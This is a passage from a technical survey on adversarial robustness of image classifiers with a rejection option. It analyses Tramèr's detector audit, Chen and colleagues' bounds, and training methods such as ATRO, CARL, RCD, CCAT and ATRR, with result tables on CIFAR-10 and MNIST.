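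The detector of Miller, Wang and Kesidis (2019) is a typical case. Its reported figures imply at least 75% robust accuracy with detection on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 2.9. If that is right, the first theorem implies that a slow classifier exists with 75% robust accuracy at half that budget, 1.45. But the best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 30% at 1.45. So either Miller and colleagues had unknowingly more than doubled the best known robust accuracy, or a better attack would defeat their detector.

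The table compares six of the claims with the best classifiers known. It covers the two detectors above and those of Hendrycks and Gimpel (2017), Lee and colleagues (2018), Roth and colleagues (2019) and Yu and colleagues (2019). ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs than CIFAR-10.

| Detector | Data and norm | Budget ε | Claimed accuracy with detection | Best known classifier at ε/2 |
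|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |
| Yu and colleagues | ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 26/255 | at least 7% | 5% |

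For 12 of the 14 detectors, the claimed accuracy exceeded the best known figure. Tramèr describes the implied classifiers as far beyond the state of the art. That fits most of them, but the margin is two points for the detector by Yu and colleagues, and four and seven points for two others. The 14 detectors are also not a random sample, because he chose papers whose results he could convert into a robust error.

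He attributes most of the excess to weak testing. Most of the papers tried a fixed set of attacks that were not adapted to the detector, then treated the results as if they covered every attack. Other researchers had already broken several of the 14 detectors with stronger attacks before the audit. This supports the method, but it also means the audit confirmed what was already known about those detectors. The method is most useful for new claims, because anyone can make the comparison before finding an attack that works.

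For CIFAR-10, Tramèr's baseline was the 2021 classifier of Rebuffi and colleagues, trained without external data. For MNIST and ImageNet, he used classifiers from 2019. Ordinary classifiers have improved since, so some of the claims might look less surprising today.

Progress has been modest, however. Bunzel's July 2026 survey found that no CIFAR-10 model on the RobustBench leaderboard was published after 2024, so the top robust accuracy, 75.28% at 8/255, dates from 2024 or earlier. *Auto-ART* (2026), a paper on a robustness-testing toolkit, treats a 2023 network with 70.69% as the state of the art among the ten it tests. Better networks may exist outside the leaderboard.

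Lee and colleagues' claim is still far-fetched, even given the newer figures. It implies 81% robust accuracy at 10/255, but no model on the leaderboard exceeds 75.28% at the smaller budget of 8/255. Miller and colleagues' claim is harder to reassess because the leaderboard tests ℓ2 robustness only at a budget of 0.5.

### The certified comparison

A certified defence comes with a proof, for each input it counts as robust, that no perturbation within the budget causes an error. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on true robust accuracy, and weak attacks cannot inflate it. Tramèr also compared a certified classifier by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) with a certified detector by Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021), on CIFAR-10 in the ℓ∞ norm.

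| Budget with rejection | Certified accuracy with rejection | Budget without rejection | Certified accuracy without rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37% | 4/255 | 39% |
| 16/255 | 32% | 8/255 | 33% |

The detector's certified accuracy at twice the classifier's budget is within two points of the classifier's, almost exactly as the theorems suggest. The detector also runs efficiently, whereas the one that the theorem would build from the classifier is slow. When both face a budget of 8/255, rejection raises certified accuracy only from 33% to 37%, because the classifier's certified accuracy falls slowly as the budget grows.

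Two pairs of numbers are weak evidence for a general rule. Tramèr also points out that the reduction means less for certified defences. With unlimited time, anyone could certify a robust classifier by checking every point in the ball, so it would not be surprising if a slow classifier had higher certified accuracy than the fast ones. The close match reflects what two training methods achieved, and a better certification method could change the numbers in either column.

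### Rejecting inputs near the boundary

Tramèr's theorems treat every rejection of a perturbed input as free. Chen and colleagues generalise the reverse construction to the case where rejecting small perturbations counts as an error. Their Theorem 1 starts from any base classifier h without rejection. The decision boundary of h is where its predicted class changes. For a chosen δ between 0 and 1, the selective classifier f_δ rejects every input within δε of the boundary and otherwise copies h. (In practice, the CPR method replaces the exact distance with a PGD search.)

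Write R_r(h) for the standard robust error of the base classifier at budget r, and s(α) for the robust error with rejection of f_δ, where rejections count as errors up to αε. The theorem states that

s(α) ≤ R_ε′(h), where ε′ = max{(α + δ)ε, (1 − δ)ε}

For the proof, take a clean input x of class y and suppose that h assigns class y to every point within ε′ of x. It is enough to show that f_δ makes no error on x, because every error of f_δ is then also an error of h at budget ε′.

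If a perturbed input x′ is within αε of x, then every point within δε of x′ is within (α + δ)ε of x, and so within ε′. The base classifier gives all of these points the class y, so x′ is not near the boundary, and f_δ accepts it with the right class. The attacker therefore cannot force a rejection with a perturbation of size αε or less.

Now suppose that f_δ accepts a perturbed input x″ within ε of x. Then h gives the same class to every point within δε of x″. Let z = δx + (1 − δ)x″, a point on the line between x and x″. Its distance from x″ is at most δε, so h gives it the same class as x″. Its distance from x is at most (1 − δ)ε, which is no more than ε′, so h gives it the class y. The class of x″ is therefore y, and the attacker cannot get a wrong answer accepted either.

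Setting α = 0 and δ = 1/2 gives ε′ = ε/2 and makes z the midpoint of x and x″. The selective classifier then rejects any input within ε/2 of the boundary, which is Tramèr's rule, and the bound becomes his theorem.

Chen and colleagues state their theorem only for two classes, but the argument above doesn't depend on the number of classes, so the upper bound also holds for ten.

### Choosing δ

A larger δ makes it harder for an attacker to get a wrong answer accepted, because the input has to move further past the boundary. It also widens the band of rejected inputs, so smaller perturbations can force a rejection. The table gives ε′ as a multiple of ε. If this value is below 1, the theorem guarantees a robust error no higher than the base classifier's at the full budget, and often lower.

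| | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0 (no rejection) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| δ = 1/4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
| δ = 1/2 (Tramèr) | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 |

With Tramèr's choice, the guarantee is strongest at α = 0, but by α = 0.5 it is no better than the base classifier's robust error. With δ = 1/4, the guarantee is weaker at α = 0 but stays constant up to α = 0.5. When α exceeds 1 − δ, the theorem does not guarantee that f_δ is at least as good as the base classifier.

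If the designer cares about one particular α, the best choice is δ = (1 − α)/2, which makes the two terms in the maximum equal and gives ε′ = (1 + α)ε/2. At α = 1, where every rejection counts as an error, δ = 0 and the classifier never rejects.

The ℓ2 results for Rebuffi and colleagues' classifier illustrate how much rejection could help. The classifier's robust accuracy was only 10% at a budget of 2.0, but 36% at 1.35. Setting δ = 0.325 gives ε′ = 1.35 for every α up to 0.35. If these figures were exact, f_δ would therefore reach a robust accuracy of at least 36% at the 2.0 budget, and it would accept every perturbation up to 0.7 on the images in that 36%. It would accept and correctly label a clean image if the base classifier is robust at 0.65, which would be true of at least 66% of images. Tramèr's choice of δ = 1/2 would require robustness at 1.0 and so would reject more clean images.

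### Can any rule do better?

Chen and colleagues also claim that their bound is tight. Their example has four points on a line, and β is a constant between 0 and 1/2.

| Point | Class | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| −4ε | −1 | (1 − β)/2 |
| −αε/4 | −1 | β/2 |
| αε/4 | +1 | β/2 |
| 4ε | +1 | (1 − β)/2 |

The base classifier predicts +1 at −ε and above, and −1 below. It therefore misclassifies the point −αε/4 but labels the other three points correctly, even under attack at ε′ = (1 + α)ε/2, so its robust error is β/2. The two inner points have different classes and lie only αε/2 apart. No selective classifier can avoid an error on both, because it would have to give +1 and −1 to the same point. So every selective classifier has a robust error of at least β/2, and the bound holds with equality, as Chen and colleagues claim.

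However, the base classifier in this example misclassifies a clean point, and its robust error is β/2 at every budget from 0 to ε. The example would equally support a bound with a much smaller ε′, so it does not show that ε′ must be this large.

In a simpler example that does show this, one point of class −1 lies at 0 and one point of class +1 lies at (1 + α)ε, each with probability 1/2, and the base classifier predicts +1 from the midpoint upwards. The midpoint is (1 + α)ε/2 from each point, so the robust error is 0 at any smaller budget and 1/2 at exactly that budget. A selective classifier that makes no error on the point of class +1 must label everything within αε of it +1, including the location ε. But an attacker can then move the point of class −1 to ε and get a wrong answer accepted. Every selective classifier therefore errs on at least one of the two points, so no rule can guarantee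 an error as low as the base classifier's robust error at a budget below (1 + α)ε/2.

This also extends the calculation at the start of the section. A classifier can be robust on two images of different classes only if they are more than (1 + α)ε apart. The required distance is ε if rejecting perturbed inputs carries no penalty (α = 0) and 2ε if every rejection counts as an error (α = 1).

### When rejection lowers the total robust loss

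Theorem 1 bounds the robustness curve but does not show whether rejection lowers the total robust loss. Chen and colleagues answer this in their Theorem 3, which assumes two classes and a base classifier with no errors on clean inputs. Let p(r) be the density of clean inputs at a distance r from the boundary. For δ up to 1/2 and a rejection loss c, the total robust loss of f_δ is

L = ∫₀^((1−δ)ε) p(r) dr + ∫_((1−δ)ε)^((1+δ)ε) c(r − δε) p(r) dr

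The first integral covers inputs so close to the boundary that the attacker can push them across it and out the other side of the rejection band. Each has a cost of 1. The second integral covers inputs that the attacker can push into the band but not past it. The near edge of the band is r − δε away, so the attacker forces a rejection there, which has a cost of c(r − δε). Inputs more than (1 + δ)ε from the boundary have no cost, since the attacker cannot push them into the band.

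The base classifier alone has a loss of 1 for every input within ε of the boundary and 0 for every other input. Rejection therefore helps with inputs whose distance from the boundary is between (1 − δ)ε and ε, where it replaces a wrong answer, and hurts with those between ε and (1 + δ)ε, where it replaces a right one.

For δ = 1/4 and the ramp loss with t = 1, we have c(r) = 1 − r/ε, and each input has the following loss.

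| Distance from the boundary | Without rejection | With rejection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7ε | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8ε | 1 | 0.45 |
| 0.95ε | 1 | 0.30 |
| 1.1ε | 0 | 0.15 |
| 1.2ε | 0 | 0.05 |
| 2ε | 0 | 0 |

If half the inputs lie 0.8ε from the decision boundary and half lie 2ε from it, the base classifier has a total robust loss of 0.5. With rejection, the attacker can get the inputs at 0.8ε rejected but not misclassified. This requires moving them by 0.55ε, and each rejection then adds a loss of 0.45, so the total robust loss falls to 0.225. But if all the inputs lie at 1.1ε, the base classifier is correct everywhere in each input's ε-ball and has a loss of 0. The selective classifier rejects inputs that the attacker has moved by 0.85ε, so its loss is 0.15.

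Rejection lowers the loss by 0.55 for each input at 0.8ε and raises it by 0.15 for each input at 1.1ε. In a mixture of the two, it therefore lowers the total loss if more than about 21% of the inputs lie at 0.8ε.

The choice of δ matters as much as the data. For inputs at 0.8ε, a δ of 0.1 leaves the loss at 1, because the rejection band is too narrow to stop the attacker. Tramèr's δ = 1/2 stops the attacker from getting a wrong answer accepted, but raises the loss from 0.45 to 0.70, because a smaller perturbation now forces a rejection. If the inputs are spread evenly over distances from (1 − δ)ε to (1 + δ)ε, with a share q of all inputs per distance of ε, the formula gives a reduction in loss of q(δ − 2δ²). The reduction is largest at δ = 1/4, where it equals q/8, and falls to zero at δ = 1/2, so Tramèr's rule would gain nothing from rejection under this loss.

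The step loss is more favourable. Chen and colleagues consider data in which every input lies at least 0.75ε from the boundary. With δ = 1/4, f_δ labels every perturbation up to 0.5ε correctly and never accepts a wrong answer within the budget. Its total robust loss is therefore 0 for every step loss with α₀ up to 1/2, while the base classifier has a loss of 1 on every input within ε of the boundary. The same selective classifier can thus suit users with different thresholds, as long as they do not mind it rejecting large perturbations.

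Theorem 3 gives an exact loss, but its proof assumes that the attacker can always get through the rejection band when the clean input is close enough to the boundary. This is true if the boundary is flat. But if the wrong class occupies only a strip thinner than 2δε, f_δ rejects the whole strip, and there may be no wrong answer for the attacker to reach. The formula then overstates the loss. With many classes and a curved boundary in thousands of dimensions, it is safer to treat the formula as an upper bound.

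The theorem also compares f_δ only with its own base classifier. Whether rejection is worthwhile depends on how f_δ compares with the best classifier that could be trained without rejection. Training can move inputs further from the boundary, and the example at 1.1ε shows that rejection may then do more harm than good.

### Can extra computation make a classifier more robust?

Finding the exact distance from an input to the decision boundary of a large network is intractable, so neither Tramèr's reverse construction nor f_δ can run exactly as defined. A certified classifier offers a safe approximation, in which the selective classifier accepts an input only if it can prove that the prediction is constant nearby. The proof may fail for some robust inputs, and the classifier would then reject them unnecessarily.

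Tramèr's audit relies on turning a selective classifier into a slow ordinary one. A slow classifier with 75% robust accuracy is surprising only if extra computation cannot easily make classifiers more robust. Tramèr says he doesn't know whether it can, but he gives reasons to doubt it. Schmidt and colleagues (2018) proved that on one artificial task a robust classifier needs more data, however much computation is available. They also found that adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, so the difficulty seems to be generalising to new images rather than fitting the training images. The slow classifier also uses its extra computation only when it labels an input, which ought to be less useful than unlimited computation during training.

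Garg and colleagues (2020) and Bubeck and colleagues (2018) constructed counterexamples on artificial data, where robust classification is possible but computationally hard. Tramèr thinks we can learn little about photographs from such tasks, because people recognise slightly altered photographs quickly, so some efficient method must exist. That is reasonable, but it may not be possible to learn an efficient method from 50,000 training images, and a slow search might succeed where current networks fail.

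The leaderboards cannot settle the matter either, because RobustBench excludes models that run an optimisation loop while classifying. In theory, computation at test time clearly helps selective classifiers, because searching the neighbourhood of each input doubles the perturbation budget they can withstand. Another way to use it is transduction, in which the learner sees unlabelled test inputs before classifying them. The theoretical analysis in *Best of Both Worlds*, by Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, suggests that combining transduction with rejection can give better guarantees than either alone. But a transductive learner has both more information and more computation than an ordinary classifier, so a gain from transduction would not show that computation alone is enough.

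## How are networks trained to reject when the cost ignores perturbation size?

A classifier that rejects every input near its decision boundary has to run a search for each image. Most researchers have instead trained networks that decide in a single pass. Some methods give the network a separate output for rejection. Others keep the usual outputs, train the network to make its confidence more reliable, and reject inputs when confidence is low. In nearly all of these methods, rejecting a perturbed input costs either a fixed amount or nothing, however small the perturbation.

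### A rejection function with a fixed cost

Kato and colleagues' ATRO (adversarial training with a rejection option) is the method closest to Chow's setting. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, it jointly trains a classifier f, whose sign gives the class, and an acceptance score a. The method rejects an input x if a(x) is zero or negative. As in Chow's rule, an accepted wrong answer costs 1 and a rejection costs c.

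For training, ATRO replaces this loss with a surrogate, the maximum hinge loss. With its two scaling constants set to 1, it is

max{ 1 + (a(x) − y·f(x))/2, c·(1 − a(x)), 0 }

The surrogate is never smaller than the real loss. If the classifier accepts a wrong answer, then a(x) is positive and y·f(x) is at most 0, so 1 + (a(x) − y·f(x))/2 exceeds 1. If it rejects, then a(x) is at most 0, so c·(1 − a(x)) is at least c.

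Suppose c = 0.3. For a given value of y·f(x), the acceptance score that minimizes the loss is positive only if y·f(x) exceeds 1.4. A network that gets the class right by a narrow margin therefore still minimizes its loss by rejecting. The loss reaches zero only when y·f(x) is at least 3.

During training, the attacker picks the point in the ball that maximises the whole expression. Wrong answers and forced rejections both raise the loss, so ATRO trains against both, but the penalty for each is about the same whether the attacker moved the input a little or a lot. Linear models need no search, because an ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε changes a linear score by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For neural networks, Kato and colleagues search for the point with PGD.

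The linear version of ATRO was tested on several small datasets. On one, named australian, the training budget was 0.001 and the attack budget was 0.01. Adversarial training without rejection had an error of 23.7%, while ATRO with c = 0.3 had an error of 16.9% and rejected 4.4% of the inputs. At an attack budget of 0.1, both had an error of 55.3% and ATRO rejected nothing. An attacker who can move the input far enough can evidently raise the acceptance score as well as change the class.

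The results for neural networks are harder to interpret. Kato and colleagues turned CIFAR-10 into a two-class task, airplanes against everything else, and trained with PGD at 4/255. Under a 200-step PGD attack at 8/255, ATRO had an error of 16.7%, compared with 32.7% for the same kind of network with a rejection option but no adversarial training. ATRO rejected only 3.8% of the attacked images, so most of the improvement must come from adversarial training rather than rejection. ATRO's error may also be higher than that of a classifier that always answers "not an airplane". If the test set kept its usual proportions, one image in ten shows an airplane, so that classifier would have an error of 10% under any attack.

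### An extra class for rejection

For ten classes it is simpler to give the network an eleventh score. The network then rejects an input when the rejection class has the highest probability, p_⊥. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, train such a network with a method they call CARL (combined abstention robustness learning). They aim to minimise

natural error + λ · adversarial error

The natural error is the share of clean inputs that the network rejects or misclassifies. The adversarial error is the share of inputs that an attacker can perturb so that the network accepts a wrong answer. Rejecting a clean input therefore counts as much as misclassifying it, while rejecting a perturbed input carries no penalty. When the adversarial error has weight λ = 2, each image counted in it adds as much to the total as two rejected clean images.

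Like ATRO, CARL trains on surrogates. For clean inputs it uses cross-entropy, −log p_y, the usual training loss for classifiers, where p_y is the probability of the true class. For perturbed inputs Laidlaw and Feizi tried two losses:

- the sum loss, −log(p_y + p_⊥)
- the product loss, (−log p_y) · (−log p_⊥)

Both losses are small when either the true class or the rejection class has a high probability. The table compares them with cross-entropy for four possible outputs on a perturbed image, using natural logarithms. The remaining probability in each output goes to wrong classes.

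| p_y | p_⊥ | Cross-entropy | Sum loss | Product loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 2.30 | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 1.61 | 5.30 |

Cross-entropy gives a confident rejection (second row) the same loss as a confident wrong answer (last row), so ordinary adversarial training would never teach the network to reject. CARL's two losses distinguish these cases, but each gives the first two rows the same value, so classifying a perturbed image correctly lowers the loss no more than rejecting it. Rejecting is presumably easier to learn, since the network does not have to tell a perturbed cat from a perturbed dog.

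The perturbed images must come from an attack that accounts for rejection. Laidlaw and Feizi found that running PGD directly on the sum or product loss often made training fail because the gradients became uninformative. They instead ran PGD on the raw class scores to raise the highest-scoring wrong class above both the true class and the rejection class. One variant of this attack focused on the true class at first and gradually shifted to the rejection class. A network trained against one variant tended to be weak against the other, so they chose between them at random during training.

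They compared CARL with the boundary rule, which uses an adversarially trained network and rejects an image if PGD can change the predicted class within a set distance. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, using the product loss for CARL. All figures are percentages, and the last column gives the adversarial error.

| Method | Clean, right | Clean, rejected | Clean, wrong | Wrong answer accepted under attack |
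|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rejection | 77.1 | 0.0 | 22.9 | 50.9 |
| Boundary rule, 4/255 | 62.9 | 30.1 | 7.0 | 29.2 |
| Boundary rule, 8/255 | 49.7 | 47.7 | 2.6 | 11.7 |
| CARL, λ = 1/4 | 76.6 | 16.8 | 6.6 | 49.3 |
| CARL, λ = 1/2 | 64.4 | 34.3 | 1.3 | 28.2 |
| CARL, λ = 1 | 52.8 | 46.5 | 0.8 | 12.1 |

Laidlaw and Feizi conclude that CARL is better than the boundary rule. On CIFAR-10 the difference is small. With λ = 1/2, CARL correctly labels 1.5 percentage points more of the clean images than the boundary rule at 4/255, and its adversarial error is 1 point lower. The reported gain is larger on MNIST, where CARL has less than half the adversarial error at the same natural error. The comparison may understate CARL's advantage, because they counted an image as an error if any of six attacks on CARL succeeded but tested the boundary rule with only a 100-step PGD attack. CARL also needs no search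 when it classifies an image.

The boundary rule's results fit the theory in the previous section. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, the rule failed on 50.3% of clean images, almost the same as the base classifier's 50.9% error under attack at that budget.

The table also shows that CARL has to reject nearly half of all clean images to bring the adversarial error down from about 50% to 12%. One benefit, according to Laidlaw and Feizi, is that CARL rarely misclassifies a clean image without rejecting it. They add that CARL networks usually reject images of pure noise, but the boundary rule also rejects 94% of them at 4/255 and all of them at 8/255.

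### Proving that no wrong answer gets through

PGD may miss a harmful perturbation during training just as it may during testing. Robust classification with detection (RCD), the method behind the certified detector in Tramèr's comparison, replaces the attack with a bound that covers every perturbation in the ball. Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, describe its loss as a weighted sum of three parts:

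- cross-entropy on clean inputs
- the worst cross-entropy for the true class anywhere in the ball, as in ordinary adversarial training
- the worst value anywhere in the ball of min{−log p_y, −log p_⊥}

The loss with the minimum works much like CARL's. It is small if, at every point in the ball, the network gives a high probability to either the true class or the rejection class. Unlike CARL, RCD also keeps the ordinary adversarial loss, which trains the network to score the true class above the wrong ones on perturbed images. None of the three parts depends on how far the attacker moved the input, and RCD's verified accuracy counts any rejection of a perturbed input as a success.

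To bound the worst case, RCD uses interval bound propagation. It starts with a range for each pixel, from x − ε to x + ε, and computes the range of each number in the next layer. If W and b are the layer's weights and offsets, then

new midpoint = W · (old midpoint) + b

new half-width = |W| · (old half-width)

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. Suppose one pixel lies within 0.1 of 0.5, another lies within 0.1 of 0.3, and a unit computes 2x₁ − 3x₂. The midpoint is 1.0 − 0.9 = 0.1 and the half-width is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, so the output lies between −0.4 and 0.6. If the network then replaces negative values with zero, the range becomes 0 to 0.6. Repeating this for each layer gives a range for every unit of the network at about the price of two ordinary passes. The ranges are safe but too wide, because the method treats the units of a layer as if an attacker could set each one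 independently, and the excess grows with every layer.

The classifier is safe against a wrong class k if, at every point in the ball, the true class or the rejection class scores higher than k. Checking each class separately can fail to prove this, because neither has to beat k everywhere. Suppose that along a path through the ball, the true class's lead over k falls steadily from 3 to −1 while the rejection class's lead rises steadily from −1 to 3. Each lead is negative somewhere, but their average is always 1, so at least one lead is positive at every point. A verifier can therefore prove safety by finding a weighted average of the two leads that stays positive for all values in the ranges. To keep the bound tight, it combines the last layer's weights before computing the range of this average.

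Baharlouei and colleagues extend RCD to several rejection classes because the perturbed images around a dataset may be too varied for one rejection class to cover. An extra layer that merged these classes into one would make the same decisions, but its bounds would be looser. In a small example with 400 points, the bounds failed for 13 points with two rejection classes and for 21 with the extra layer.

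On CIFAR-10, small networks improved as the number of rejection classes rose from one to four, but then got worse, and with ten classes they did worse than with one. Most of the rejection classes were catching the same perturbed images. Baharlouei and colleagues therefore penalise a rejection class if its average weight in the verifier's calculation falls too low. With this penalty, performance stayed near its best with anywhere from four to ten classes.

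They report gains in verified accuracy of more than 5% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on MNIST over a single rejection class. The gain is smaller against an actual attack. For deep networks on MNIST, a PGD attack with a budget of 0.4 succeeded on 4.15% of images against RCD and 3.91% against the extension, while the clean error rose from 4.74% to 4.97%. An ordinary adversarially trained network had a clean error of 2.91%, and the attack succeeded on 11.35% of images. Training with rejection and bounds cut the attack's success by more than half but added about two errors per hundred clean images.

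### A threshold on the confidence of a robust network

The simplest way to add rejection is to train the network adversarially as usual and then set a confidence threshold. Researchers usually choose the threshold so that the network accepts a fixed share, such as 95% or 99%, of the clean images it labels correctly. This choice assigns no cost to rejections that an attacker forces. Training still treats rejecting a perturbed input as an error, because the loss is low only when the network gives the true class a high probability.

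Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested such a threshold on CIFAR-10 in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*. They attacked an adversarially trained network with ten steps of PGD at 8/255. Without rejection, the network labelled 53.6% of the attacked images correctly. With a threshold that accepted 95% of the correctly labelled clean images, it was right on 57.2% of the attacked images it accepted. For a network without adversarial training, accuracy was about 0.2% with or without the threshold, because the attack produced wrong answers with high confidence.

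A gain of under four points is modest, especially as this attack did not try to get past the threshold. The accuracy on accepted images also doesn't measure how many attacked images the network rejected. Yet a plain threshold is a useful baseline, because it adds no computation to training or classification, and several more elaborate methods have failed to beat it. In the same paper's tests on all ten classes, adversarial training with a threshold outperformed both ATRO and CARL under a PGD attack on the classifier.

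In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) argue that the threshold does so little because adversarial training teaches the network to be confident on perturbed images as well as clean ones. An attacker can then find perturbations just outside the ball used in training that the network misclassifies with high confidence. On MNIST, a network they trained at a budget of 0.3 and fitted with a threshold had a robust error of 1.7% at that budget but 100% at 0.4.

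### Training the network to lose confidence

Stutz and colleagues therefore train the opposite behaviour with CCAT, the method behind the MNIST digit reader that rejected almost unchanged images. Half of each training batch consists of clean images with their ordinary labels. For the other half, an attacker searches the ball for the point where the network's probability for any one wrong class is highest, because only a confident wrong answer gets past the threshold.

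The label for the perturbed image is a mixture. If the attacker moved the image by r, and there are K classes, the target distribution is

w(r) · (true label) + (1 − w(r)) · (1/K for every class), where w(r) = (1 − r/ε)^10

For any perturbation larger than ε, w(r) would be 0, so at the edge of the ball the target assigns the same probability to every class. Stutz and colleagues expect a network to extend this uniform prediction to larger perturbations and other kinds of attack more easily than it would extend a confident label.

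Training with a uniform target discourages confident answers, even correct ones. Suppose an image at the edge of the ball plainly shows a 7, and the network gives the class "7" a probability of 0.91 and every other digit 0.01. The cross-entropy with the target is 4.15, but it would be 2.30 if the network spread its probability evenly. CCAT therefore rewards low confidence on heavily perturbed images, which leads to rejection even when the network could have classified the digit correctly.

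The exponent of 10 makes the target fall very fast. The following figures are calculated from the formula, using ten classes and the budget of 0.3 that Stutz and colleagues used to train on MNIST.

| Perturbation r | r/ε | Weight w(r) | Target probability of the true class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.004 | 0.013 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| 0.02 | 0.067 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
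| 0.075 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0.10 |

The weight on the true label falls to one half at r = 0.02, which is about five of the 255 brightness steps. This may explain why Chen and colleagues could make their CCAT network reject almost every digit with a change of at most 0.02, but few with a change of 0.004. If the network follows its targets, any threshold between 0.55 and 0.89 would produce this pattern. For colour images, the weight falls over even fewer brightness steps. Stutz and colleagues trained on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, with a budget of 0.03. Changing the pixels by a single step there lowers the target probability to 0.32, below their threshold of about 0.6.

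The targets can't be the whole explanation, because the attack used in training searches for confident wrong answers and nothing keeps it close to the clean image. The network may therefore be trained on few examples with very small perturbations, and its behaviour on such inputs would depend on how it interpolates between the clean images and the edge of the ball.

The weight w(r) is the ramp rejection loss with t = 10, but CCAT uses the perturbation size to set labels, not as a cost of rejection. A method that treated it as a cost would also search for the smallest perturbation that the network rejects and train the network to accept it, but CCAT does no such search. Its evaluation assigns no cost to rejecting any perturbed image.

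CCAT has better clean accuracy than ordinary adversarial training. Stutz and colleagues explain this with two points on a line, one of class 2 at 0 and one of class 1 at ε. In ordinary adversarial training, the attacker can move either point onto the other, so the network is trained on two conflicting, confident labels at the same place and misclassifies the rarer class. If 30% of the data lie at 0, its error is 30%. CCAT's mixed labels give a copy moved by ε equal probability of being either class, so the network still predicts the clean label at each point and its error is zero. On CIFAR-10, CCAT had a clean error of 10.1%, compared with 8.3% for ordinary training and 16.6% for adversarial training in which half the images were clean.

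The robustness test ran seven attacks on each image, with up to 50 restarts each, and kept the most confident wrong answer. All networks could reject inputs, using a confidence threshold that accepted 99% of correctly classified clean images. On MNIST, at a perturbation budget of 0.4, which is larger than the training budget, CCAT had a robust error of 11.9%, compared with 100% for adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, at the training budget of 0.03, CCAT did worse than adversarial training, with an error of 68.4% compared with 62.7%. Attacks developed later got considerably more wrong answers past CCAT's threshold.

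### Rejecting mistakes instead of perturbations

An adversarially trained network labels about half of the attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, and rejecting the correctly labeled ones gains nothing. Pang and colleagues therefore argue that a network should learn to reject the inputs it misclassifies, whether or not they are perturbed. Their method is adversarial training with rectified rejection (ATRR).

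It starts from the true confidence, the probability that the network gives to the true class. Consider inputs where the network's ordinary confidence, the probability it gives to its predicted class, is above 1/2. If the prediction is right, the two confidences are equal, so the true confidence is also above 1/2. If the prediction is wrong, the true confidence is below 1/2, because less than 1/2 of the probability is left for all the other classes. A threshold of 1/2 on the true confidence would therefore perfectly separate right from wrong predictions among these inputs, even under attack.

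This is less remarkable than it sounds, because computing the true confidence requires the true label, and anyone who has the label can check the prediction directly. The argument is useful only if the network can estimate the true confidence without the label. ATRR adds a small second output A(x), between 0 and 1, which shares most of the network with the classifier. The estimate is the rectified confidence:

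rectified confidence = confidence · A(x)

Ideally, A(x) is 1 when the prediction is right. When it is wrong, A(x) should be the true confidence divided by the confidence. Suppose an attacked picture of a cat gets a probability of 0.6 for "dog" and 0.3 for "cat". The ideal A(x) is 0.5, and the rectified confidence is 0.3. Another attacked picture is classified correctly with a confidence of 0.5, so its ideal A(x) is 1 and its rectified confidence is 0.5. A threshold on ordinary confidence would reject the second picture before the first, while a threshold of 0.4 on rectified confidence would reject only the first.

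ATRR's training loss is the classifier's adversarial loss plus a binary cross-entropy that pulls the rectified confidence towards the true confidence. Both terms use the attacker's perturbed images. The loss contains no cost of rejection, and the user sets the rejection threshold after training. Unlike CARL and CCAT, ATRR still fully rewards the network for labelling a perturbed image correctly, and trains it to accept that image.

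Pang and colleagues also prove that the rectified confidence can still separate right predictions from wrong ones when the estimate A(x) is imperfect. Suppose A(x) is within ξ/2 of its ideal value, for some ξ below 1, and the classifier accepts only inputs with a confidence p above 1/(2 − ξ). For a right prediction, A(x) is at least 1 − ξ/2, so the rectified confidence is at least p(1 − ξ/2), which exceeds 1/2. For a wrong prediction, the true confidence is at most 1 − p, so the rectified confidence is at most 1 − p + pξ/2 = 1 − p(1 − ξ/2), which is below 1/2. With ξ = 0.2, for example, A(x) may be off by 0.1 if the confidence exceeds 0.56.

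The method's weak point is its assumption that A(x) is accurate at the perturbed image, since an attacker who knows the method will look for an image where it is not. Pang and colleagues discuss this problem, which is similar to Tramèr's argument that detection is nearly as hard as classification. They show that learning A(x) to within a given ξ amounts to a classification problem with about 2/ξ classes, or 20 classes for ξ = 0.1. A network that is right on 90% of CIFAR-10 might be right on 70% of a version with 100 classes, so they expect A(x) to be accurate enough on 70% to 90% of test images when it is not under attack. They accept that keeping A(x) accurate throughout the ball would be like training a certified classifier, and certified classifiers for CIFAR-10 are far less accurate. They also report that the network is confident enough for the guarantee to apply on only about half of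 the attacked images.

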